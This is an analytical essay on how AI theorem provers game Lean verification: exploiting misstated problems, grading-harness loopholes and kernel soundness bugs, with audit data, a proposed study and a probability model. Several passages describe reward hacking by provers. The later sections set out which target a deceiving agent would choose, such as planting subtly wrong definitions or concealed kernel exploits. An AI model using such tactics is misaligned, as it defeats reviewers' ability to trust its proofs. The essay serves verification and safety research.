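The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked much more thoroughly than the proofs that provers produce in bulk. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the results on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 of the proof's files compiled in Lean 4.33.1, and Lean's kernel replayed every one without a rejection. Three independent checkers (nanoda, lean4lean and the newer con-leche) also accepted the proof.

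Those extra checkers mattered because Lean 4.33.1 came out before the release that fixed the three bugs Selsam had reported. Unless Lean's developers had already added the fixes to 4.33.1, its proof kernel still had those bugs, and the kernel's acceptance alone could not rule out that a proof exploited one of them.

The claim that solution search has never exploited a proof kernel rests on much weaker checks. It might be true, or it might seem true only because nobody has used a method that could find a counterexample.

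### Audits that repeat the same mistake

If a prover exploits a soundness bug to get a false theorem accepted, rerunning the proof in the same version of Lean will give the same result. Listing the proof's axioms won't reveal the problem either. Only a checker without the bug can catch it, or a person who reads the proof and sees that something is wrong.

None of the audits of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs used an independent checker. Xu listed axioms. GasStationManager and Tsoukalas ran SafeVerify, which replays proofs in Lean's own proof kernel. Yang and colleagues inspected axioms using the version of Mathlib each prover had used. An old version of Mathlib needs an old version of Lean, so most soundness bugs that a prover might have exploited would also have been present in their audit.

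The audits that did use independent checkers concern single famous theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that members of the Lean community ran the hundreds of thousands of lines of the Navier–Stokes proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed.

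Uneven detection can badly distort a count. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 accepted proofs exploit misstated problems and 10 exploit a soundness bug. If readers spot half of the misstatements, and everyone reruns the same proof kernel, which accepts the soundness exploits again, the published count will be 20 to 0, the same as if there had been no soundness exploits.

Someone could run an independent checker on the 635 published proofs that Yang and colleagues audited. If it rejected none, the rate of soundness exploits among such proofs would probably be below 3/635, or about 0.5%. Tsoukalas's 4% figure for misstatements comes from so few cases that the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Even with no rejections, the check would therefore barely separate the rate of soundness exploits from the rate of misstatements.

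There is some indirect evidence that doesn't need a second checker. Heavy use of a soundness bug would probably have shown up in implausibly high scores or in "solutions" to false problems, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues did not see. A handful of isolated cases could have escaped notice. They would be hardest to notice on ordinary benchmark problems, where everyone expects a proof to exist and nobody reads it. (Those are also the problems on which a prover has least need of an exploit.)

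### What the laboratories don't publish

Most attempts by provers happen inside companies. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, wrote in March 2026 that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat by exploiting implementation bugs. He is well placed to hear about such cases, so his remark is good evidence that the published record is incomplete. But we can infer little from it about which layer the missing cases belong to, since the proof kernel, the elaborator and a company's own scripts can all have implementation bugs.

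The published cases also give few details, including about how OpenAI found Selsam's bugs. In May 2025, Rute pointed out that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen the model's reasoning behind its `apply?` proofs. He thought the model might have treated the trick as a legitimate step. Seeing the reasoning would help distinguish a prover that found a flaw by accident from one that searched for it.

Companies probably leave more harness flaws than soundness bugs unreported, though. If a model finds a loophole in a company's private script, an engineer can fix it that afternoon and has no reason to tell anyone. But Lean is shared software, so a company that finds a soundness bug in it has to report the bug to get a lasting fix, unless it wants to maintain its own version of the proof kernel. Lean's release notes then describe the bug, though the company may still leave out how it found it. A company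 that never rechecks its proofs with a second checker may not know it has anything to report.

### What makes the news

Once somebody finds a soundness bug, it attracts far more attention than a misstated problem. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" was discussed on X, LinkedIn and Mastodon as well as among Lean users. VulnCheck also gave it an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Even the string bug, which was outside the proof kernel, prompted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits. By contrast, Tsoukalas's corrections to PutnamBench only lowered DeepSeek's score by two problems.

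Publicity can make soundness bugs look more common than they are, relative to other flaws. But nearly all the publicized ones came from flaw search, or probably did. No soundness exploits are known from solution search, leaving aside the dispute about what Kumar asked for, so publicity can't have exaggerated their number there. If anything, it makes the absence of known cases a little more convincing, because anyone who caught a prover using a soundness bug to win a benchmark would have had good reason to publicize it.

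Specification flaws have a different bias, because they are found when somebody reads the statement, and famous problems get many readers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint announcement by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which certified both the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and the proof within about a day. For Navier–Stokes, Superinteressante reports that mathematicians are still debating whether the theorem OpenAI proved answers the original question.

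Less famous results depend on a few specialists to check them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results with Lean proofs, including solutions to several Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, and that none of the ten had been peer reviewed.

No expert will ever read most of the thousands of machine-translated statements that companies use for training. Provers make most of their attempts on statements like these, so the published cases probably understate specification flaws by a wide margin. This supports the ordering, because a complete count would add many misstatements and would have to add even more soundness exploits to put the checker first.

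People are more likely to read a statement after a prover has solved it suspiciously fast. Once they find a misstatement, they stop looking, so they might never notice if the same proof also exploited a soundness bug.

### How much depends on the definitions

The first row below uses the definition of "checker" that has applied so far, and the other rows change it:

| What the checker includes | Checker flaws exploited in solution search | Ways to prove `False` found with AI |
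|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel, and runtime faults that mislead it | None known | About 15 |
| Proof kernel's own code only | None known | One fewer |
| Compiled code used by `native_decide` as well | None known | One more |
| Elaborator as well | DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs | About 15 |

Moving the runtime or `native_decide` makes hardly any difference. The second row leaves out the overflowing memory count bug, and the third row adds the string bug. Kimina-Prover's eleven `native_decide` proofs are not counted because none is a known exploit.

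Whether the elaborator counts as part of the checker matters much more. If it does, DeepSeek's `apply?` trick exploited a checker flaw, and no harness flaws remain among the known exploits by theorem provers. The checker would then come second in the ordering and the harness last.

Lean's designers never meant anyone to trust the elaborator, so a definition of the checker that excludes it is better for asking whether proof kernels are reliable. Including the elaborator has some merit, since many users take "Lean compiled my file" as the verdict. Still, in theorem proving, the evidence that search finds harness flaws before soundness bugs comes almost entirely from one bug in one old version of Lean. Code optimization has many more examples of harness flaws, but it has no proof kernel to compare them with.

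Specification flaws stay ahead under every definition in the table. Provers are known to have exploited eight misstated problems, and these count as specification flaws wherever one draws the checker's boundary. The harness gets more weight if one counts undeserved passes instead of distinct flaws, because the `apply?` trick is a single flaw that let through several proofs, whereas a misstated problem usually lets through only one.

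Even in a list of proof-kernel repairs, the number of soundness problems depends on what one counts. Of the 12 changes in version 4.33.0, Lean's release notes describe four as fixing soundness bugs, one as fixing a soundness issue in the system for dividing code into files, and one as addressing a possible soundness issue. Only two of these six affected people who used Comparator. One could therefore report two, four, five or six soundness problems from the same notes. VulnCheck's entry instead covers two missing checks under one number.

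### A study that could settle it

The best test would follow one prover through one training run and keep everything it got accepted, not just one proof per problem. The study would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a prover with an ordinary grading script and tell it only to prove theorems. They use a version of Lean with a known soundness bug, such as one from before July 2026, and a base model trained before anyone published the bug. Otherwise there may be no soundness bug to find, or the model may simply remember one.
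2. They save every accepted proof, with its compiled form and the training step at which it appeared.
3. They recheck all of these proofs with Comparator and with current versions of several independent checkers.
4. Experts read a random sample of the statements that the prover "solved", without seeing the proofs. If a statement is wrong, the researchers work out whether the proof took advantage of the mistake.

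The independent checkers need different origins. lean4lean contained a bug copied from the official proof kernel, and nanoda shared another of the kernel's bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference, the overflowing memory count could affect only checkers built on Lean's runtime, which is a reason not to rely solely on checkers written in Lean. Mint reports that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Rute has also suggested translating Lean proofs into other systems, such as Rocq, and checking them there.

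The computing is manageable only if the researchers check Mathlib once and then add the proofs in large batches. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker written from scratch that checks Mathlib in about 37 minutes. A run of 1,000 rounds the size of DeepSeek's would make about 8.2 million attempts. If 30% passed, that would leave about 2.5 million proofs, and rechecking all of Mathlib for each would take about 170 years of machine time.

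A rejection by an independent checker would not by itself show that the original checker is unsound, because the independent checker can have bugs that make it reject good proofs. Some checkers also stop without a verdict, as kiota did on a test named `navier-stokes-euler`. Someone would have to reduce each disputed proof to a small example and work out which program was wrong. A proof that Comparator rejects because the submission changed the statement is a harness exploit.

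All the checkers might also share a soundness bug. GasStationManager's canaries would help here, because if every checker accepted a proof of a false statement, that would reveal the bug.

A sample of 500 statements would be enough for a useful estimate. If 4% of the solved problems were misstated in a way the prover exploited, the experts would find about 20, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.7 percentage points. The experts would learn how common such exploits are from that sample, but to find out when they began, they would also need to read the statements of problems solved early in training.

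The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Misstatements and harness flaws exploited, no soundness exploits | The ordering holds for this prover, and soundness exploits are probably rarer than about one in a million accepted proofs |
| Soundness exploits appear, but later than the others | The ordering holds, but ordinary training can reach soundness bugs |
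| A soundness exploit appears first, although easier flaws were available | The ordering fails for this run, and earlier audits may well have missed similar cases |
| No exploits of any kind | Nothing about the order |

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the proofs are independent. A prover in training writes many similar proofs, so the real limit would be looser. The third result could also be luck, so the researchers would have to repeat the run several times before generalizing from it. A university group could do all this with a small open prover, but only the companies could do it with their strongest models, and they may already have saved the proofs they would need.

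## Would much stronger optimizers, or agents that want to break the checker, reverse the order?

A study of today's provers would reveal little about much stronger ones, or about agents that set out to break the checker. In the race between the layers, the checker comes first with probability

$$\frac{q_C}{q_S + q_H + q_C},$$

where $q_S$, $q_H$ and $q_C$ are the chances that one attempt exploits the specification, the harness and the checker. Running the search faster doesn't change this fraction. The order reverses only if greater skill raises $q_C$ much faster than the other two, if people repair the statements and the harness until $q_S$ and $q_H$ are close to zero, or if the agent deliberately looks for a soundness bug.

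### Does skill favour the longest exploits?

Skill should help most with exploits that take many steps. Suppose a misstatement takes one step to exploit, a harness loophole two and a soundness bug four, and a stronger model is $m$ times as likely to get each step right. The three chances then grow by factors of $m$, $m^2$ and $m^4$. Starting from the invented values used earlier, this gives:

| $m$ | $q_S$ | $q_H$ | $q_C$ | Chance that the checker comes first |
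|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 1 in 120 |

The gap closes quickly, but the growth stops when a step's probability of success reaches 1. At $m = 100$, the misstatement and the loophole work on every attempt, and the soundness bug works on one in ten. In this model, a four-step exploit can overtake a one-step exploit only if each of its steps is easier than the single step. This could happen with a misstatement that takes real mathematics to exploit, such as the version of Erdős problem 125 with the wrong kind of density, but not with a contradictory hypothesis that one familiar command exposes.

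The events of 2026 are consistent with a steep rise in $q_C$. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing in Lean's official proof kernel. By mid-September, people working with newer models had reported five soundness bugs that affected it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a security advisory on the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", quotes de Moura's prediction that this will keep happening, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Brossard's exploit relied on an engineered coincidence between two expressions. Such a coincidence would almost never arise by chance, but someone who knows what is needed can search for it directly. Still, nobody has published how long most of these searches took, so part of the rise may come from more people looking.

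The same skill also finds more flaws outside the proof kernel. During a trial of a general code-review skill, GPT-5.6 found the string bug in compiled code that Trail of Bits reported. Gopinathan argues in *who watches the watchers*, a post about the lean-zip test, that the cost of finding security bugs is collapsing and that most software now running was never built for such scrutiny. A harness contains plenty of that software, including the operating system, the sandbox and the build tools. METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. If skill multiplies $q_H$, $q_S$ and $q_C$ by the same factor, their order doesn't change.

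Everyone who uses Lean shares one proof kernel, so fixing a soundness bug removes it for everyone who upgrades. If Lean's developers run the strongest available model on the kernel before each release and fix the bugs it finds, a prover of similar strength will rarely find the ones that remain. But misstatements keep appearing, because every new problem brings a new statement. The checker is most exposed when a company trains a prover clearly stronger than the models that audited the checker.

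A known bug can need more than one fix. One of the three bugs that Selsam reported was a faulty test for propositions. According to Lean (2026), the code for inductive types had a copy that still used the old test and needed its own fix. Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, included both fixes, along with fixes for Selsam's other two bugs. Selsam's three were the newest known soundness bugs in Lean as of the Lean Language Reference's notes for 14 September.

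### What remains when the easier routes are closed?

In the discussion that Rute began, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where visitors would paste a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis into a single text box, and the site would either congratulate them or report the first error. He thought the statement had already received enough scrutiny. The remaining risks were a soundness bug and a flaw in the website itself, which would have to accept arbitrary text from strangers. If the site ran Comparator and Comparator's sandbox worked, a visitor could succeed only with a valid proof or a soundness bug.

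A collection of problems is harder to harden than one famous statement. Let $f$ be the share of problems that still have a misstatement or loophole within the prover's reach, and assume that the prover always exploits it. Among the rest, let $u$ be the share with no honest proof within reach. Finally, let $c$ be the chance that a search on one of those problems hits a soundness bug before it stops. Soundness exploits then outnumber all other exploits when

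$$(1-f)\,u\,c > f.$$

Suppose $f$ is 4%, the estimate from Tsoukalas's check of solved PutnamBench problems, and $u$ is 1, meaning the prover can't solve any of the remaining problems honestly. The condition then requires $c$ to exceed about 4.2%. In a blind search of $n$ attempts, $c$ is roughly $n q_C$ when $c$ is small. If $q_C$ is one in a billion, the search needs about 42 million attempts per problem, which is 14,000 times AlphaProof Nexus's limit of 3,000 rounds. If careful review cut $f$ to 0.1%, about a million attempts would be enough. Both attempt counts double if half of the remaining problems have honest proofs within the prover's reach.

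Hardening the harness also protects the checker. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list six confirmed or possible soundness problems, only two of which affected people who used Comparator. If all six were equally easy to exploit, switching to Comparator would cut $q_C$ to a third and triple the number of attempts needed. But an agent whose code runs beside the proof kernel has little reason to exploit a soundness bug, because it has what Lean's developers call "blunter" ways to cheat.

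These figures change completely if the agent looks for soundness bugs on purpose. Suppose finding one takes $h$ hours on average and the agent spends $T$ hours looking during each problem it can't solve. Then

$$c = 1 - e^{-T/h}.$$

With Stérin's average of 7.2 hours per proof of `False`, $c$ exceeds 4.2% once the agent has spent about 18 minutes per problem. Lean's official proof kernel is a harder target than the average checker in that search. If finding a proof of `False` in it took 1,000 times as long, the agent would need about 300 hours per problem to reach the same 4.2%. That is a long time for one problem, but an agent that remembers its exploit can reuse it on every later one.

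Hardening makes a reversal possible, but blind search would also need an enormous number of attempts to produce one. A reversal is more likely to come from a deliberate search for flaws in the checker. Even a very strong prover that never looks at the checker will probably keep exploiting the few misstatements that reviewers miss.

### Why would an agent prefer a soundness bug?

An obvious reason is that a proof of `False` works on every theorem. If finding one takes $h_C$ hours and exploiting each misstatement takes $h_S$ hours, the soundness bug is cheaper once the agent wants more than

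$$N = \frac{h_C}{h_S}$$

undeserved theorems. With 7.2 hours for the soundness bug and an invented five minutes for each misstatement, the break-even point is about 86 theorems. Even below that number, the agent may have no choice, because most statements don't contain an exploitable mistake.

But this comparison leaves out the harness. A loophole in a grading script can also work on every problem, and a script is usually far easier to break than a proof kernel. An agent that wants one exploit for every problem has more reason to attack the checker only if somebody has already fixed the harness's loopholes, or if the agent wants a proof that other people's harnesses will also accept.

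Concealment is a stronger motive for attacking the checker. When a proof exploits a checker bug, a reader who compares the formal statement with the original problem finds nothing wrong, because the statement is correct. Brossard's demonstration proved 0 = 1 with no axioms, passed Lean's strictest level of kernel checking and passed again on replay. An agent that wanted to persuade people it had proved a famous conjecture would have good reason to exploit such a bug, since experts would read the statement.

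A proof that exploits a soundness bug may not stay hidden, however. Once Lean's developers fix the bug, anybody who rechecks the proof with the new version will see it fail. But every correct checker will go on accepting a proof of a subtly wrong statement, because it is a valid proof of that statement. An agent that wants to fool people for ten years may therefore do better with a bad definition than with a soundness bug.

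An agent that writes its own definitions can also plant a bad one with very little effort. Formalizing a whole research paper may introduce hundreds of definitions, and a single changed condition can make a later theorem trivial. In the discussion that Rute began, Chow considered an ordinary lemma in a preprint much harder to deal with systematically than a well-known conjecture, because even with a cooperative author, an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original. Joseph Myers noted in the same discussion that the Formal Conjectures project relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files that were not yet in Mathlib. Those lines could also contain mistakes, deliberate or not, and fewer people read them than read Mathlib.

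The best choice therefore depends on who controls the statement:

| Situation | Likely target for an agent that wants to deceive |
|---|---|
| The agent writes the statement and its definitions | A subtly wrong definition |
| Somebody else wrote a new statement that few people have read | An existing misstatement, if there is one |
| Experts have reviewed the statement, but the harness is weak | The harness |
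| Experts have reviewed the statement, and Comparator guards the harness | The checker |

An attacker might also want to discredit other people's proofs. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires formal verification at its highest levels. Brossard argues that if a manufacturer had used Lean to meet that requirement, the soundness bug would undermine the evidence until somebody rechecked the proofs on a repaired kernel. The attacker may be unable to change the project's theorem, and so unable to plant a definition, but could still exploit the checker by hiding a metaprogram in a package that the project imports.

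Money might also motivate people to break the checker. Niels Voss, also in the discussion that Rute began, recalled a proposal to automatically pay people who prove theorems in Lean. Carneiro warned that this would encourage people to find and abuse exploits, while Voss thought that might not be entirely bad. A bounty on a set of hard, carefully stated theorems would reward the kind of search that can reverse the order, though it would also expose bugs if claimants had to publish their proofs.

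### How much protection does another checker give?

A blind search is much less likely to succeed if an exploit must also get past an independent checker such as nanoda. If a share $s$ of the exploits that get past Lean's proof kernel also get past nanoda, the chance of success per attempt falls from $q_C$ to $s q_C$. If the two programs' errors were unrelated, $s$ would be tiny, because an exploit built for one would get past the other only by coincidence.

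Lean's release notes and de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes, allow a rough estimate. They cover five recent soundness bugs for which nanoda's behaviour is known:

| Bug affecting Lean's proof kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in nested types | Catches it, apart from old versions with a separate bug | Had the same bug |
| Expressions that simplify to `Prop` | Catches it | Not reported |
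| Stored equalities | Catches both known exploits | Not reported |
| Faulty test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
| Overflowing memory count | Not affected | Not reported, but it runs on Lean's runtime |

nanoda shared one of the five. This suggests that turning it on removes about four in five usable soundness bugs, which is helpful but a long way from making them vanish. With only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

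Checkers can fail together for several reasons. One is copied code, which is how lean4lean got the bug in nested types. Another is that Lean has no complete written specification of its logic, according to Thomas, a Lean metaprogrammer at the Mathlib Initiative and one of the two specialists who bet on a flawed proof. He says that in practice the logic is whatever the kernel accepts, so anyone who writes a new checker has to learn some of the rules from the kernel and may copy its mistakes. Checkers can also share a faulty library. Until August 2026, Lean's portable Linux releases used an old, faulty version of the arithmetic library GMP. A checker that uses the same version might repeat the resulting errors, which a checker without GMP would catch.

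For an agent that reads the source code, the costs of fooling two checkers may add up instead of multiplying. If a soundness bug in Lean takes $h_1$ hours to find, one in nanoda takes $h_2$, and combining them takes $w$, the total is

$$h_1 + h_2 + w.$$

At Stérin's average rate, finding both bugs would take about 14 hours, plus $w$. The uncertain part is $w$, and some pairs of bugs can't be combined at all. Both checkers have to accept every declaration in the proof, so an exploit against Lean fails if nanoda rejects any part of it. The Collatz proof succeeded because Lean's kernel never inspected one expression, so any expression could go there, including the one in the proof, which the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A bug that requires one particular expression leaves much less of this freedom than a missing check does.

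Brossard took that case as evidence that rechecking with an independent program had not been enough. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the exploit needed two separate bugs and the one in nanoda already had a fix. Each is right about different users, since the current nanoda protected against the exploit but a copy from a week earlier did not. Lean's developers therefore advise people who expect malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean.

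More checkers should help further, because a proof has to pass all of them. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June list nanobruijn, another checker written in Rust, alongside the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Thomas hopes that enough variety would make fooling them all at once impractical, even for much stronger models. A checker for a different logic would probably add more than another program modelled on the official kernel. Glazer suggested translating Lean proofs into Metamath, a much simpler system, inside a virtual machine and keeping only the raw proof. The translated statement would also need checking, to make sure it means the same as the original theorem.

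Breitner's lean-inductive-models takes a step in this direction for inductive types, where several of the recent bugs were, and it already catches both exploits of the stored-equalities bug. Thomas describes the wider idea as translating Lean's declarations into simpler ones and then checking the translation with a verified program for a simpler logic. Lean's kernel also has a new internal check that compares the type of each induction rule it generates with how the rule computes. The two disagreed in the stored-equalities exploits. An agent that finds a similar bug elsewhere now also has to get past that check.

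### What would a proof about the checker achieve?

Developers can also prove that the checker is correct. Candle, the verified checker that Kumar helped to write, implements the simpler logic of HOL Light, so it can't check a Lean proof directly. For Lean, Carneiro and others are working on a proof that lean4lean follows Lean's rules. A complete proof would rule out errors like a missing check in lean4lean's code. In the race model, it would reduce $q_C$ towards zero. If the other layers were also hardened, an agent would have almost no way to pass except with an honest proof.

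According to Thomas, inductive types, especially nested ones, are among the last areas that still lack a formal treatment in lean4lean. The bug behind the Collatz proof was in that area. Users can therefore trust a partly verified checker too much if they don't know which parts the proof covers.

Verification also depends on people stating Lean's logic correctly, since they must write it down before they can prove that a checker follows it. If their version permits an inconsistent rule, a perfectly verified checker will apply that rule. The error would be in the statement proved about the checker, but anyone who relied on the checker would see it as a soundness bug. This is a better problem than an error somewhere in 20,000 lines of code, because a written set of rules is shorter and mathematicians can study it.

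The proof normally covers the checker's source code or compiled program, but not the physical computer that runs it. Max, the other party to the bet, mentions Rowhammer, an attack that reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. He can imagine an innocent-looking tactic that corrupts memory in a similar way and breaks soundness. No one has shown such an attack on Lean, and running the checker again on a different machine would probably expose it.

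A verified checker does not protect against a wrong goal. It would accept a proof of the miniF2F problem with the contradictory fourth root, because the proof is valid. Verified checkers would make soundness bugs rarer but leave misstatements in place, which would strengthen the predicted order.

### A $256 bet

Max and Thomas announced their bet in September 2026. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

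- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that claims a significant result and passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it and discuss it on the Lean community's forum.
- Despite this attention, it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed.

The flaw may be a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean, broadly understood. The loser pays $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

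The Collatz "disproof" probably wouldn't have met these terms. Gopinathan reported the exact bug three days after its publication, but recognising that there was a bug took less time, because by Max's account anyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was cheating.

Max expects the checker, or something underneath it, to fail. Companies have a strong commercial reason to train models on Lean, and he argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He doubts people will catch every soundness bug, because some may be extremely well hidden. He has about eight years' experience with formal methods but says he isn't an expert on Lean.

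Thomas also expects more soundness bugs in Lean, and expects stronger AI systems to find and exploit them, but he disagrees about how long an exploit could go undetected once experts examined it. Comparator's export turns the submission into plain data, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the submitter's code. They can examine each declaration with as many tools as they like. For example, the elaborator rejects the malformed type from the Collatz proof when it is written back out as ordinary source code. A program could run this check on every declaration and list the ones that fail, though some legitimate declarations might fail too.

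Thomas is less confident about large files. A short exploit in a short file is easy to find, but a model can produce 100 million lines, and the suspicious part could be anywhere. He also concedes that his analysis barely covers misstatements in the trusted file. This gap is serious because his tools look for declarations that behave strangely, and a wrong definition behaves normally. Experts could inspect every proof term and find nothing wrong, even though the theorem doesn't express the famous result.

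The terms count a misstatement and a soundness bug equally, so Max could win without any checker failing. He is more likely to win through a soundness bug if the conjecture is short, famous and already stated in Mathlib, but Thomas has a good chance of exposing the bug in time with his tools. A misstatement is more likely in a new result that depends on hundreds of AI-written definitions, and 48 hours may not be long enough to find it.
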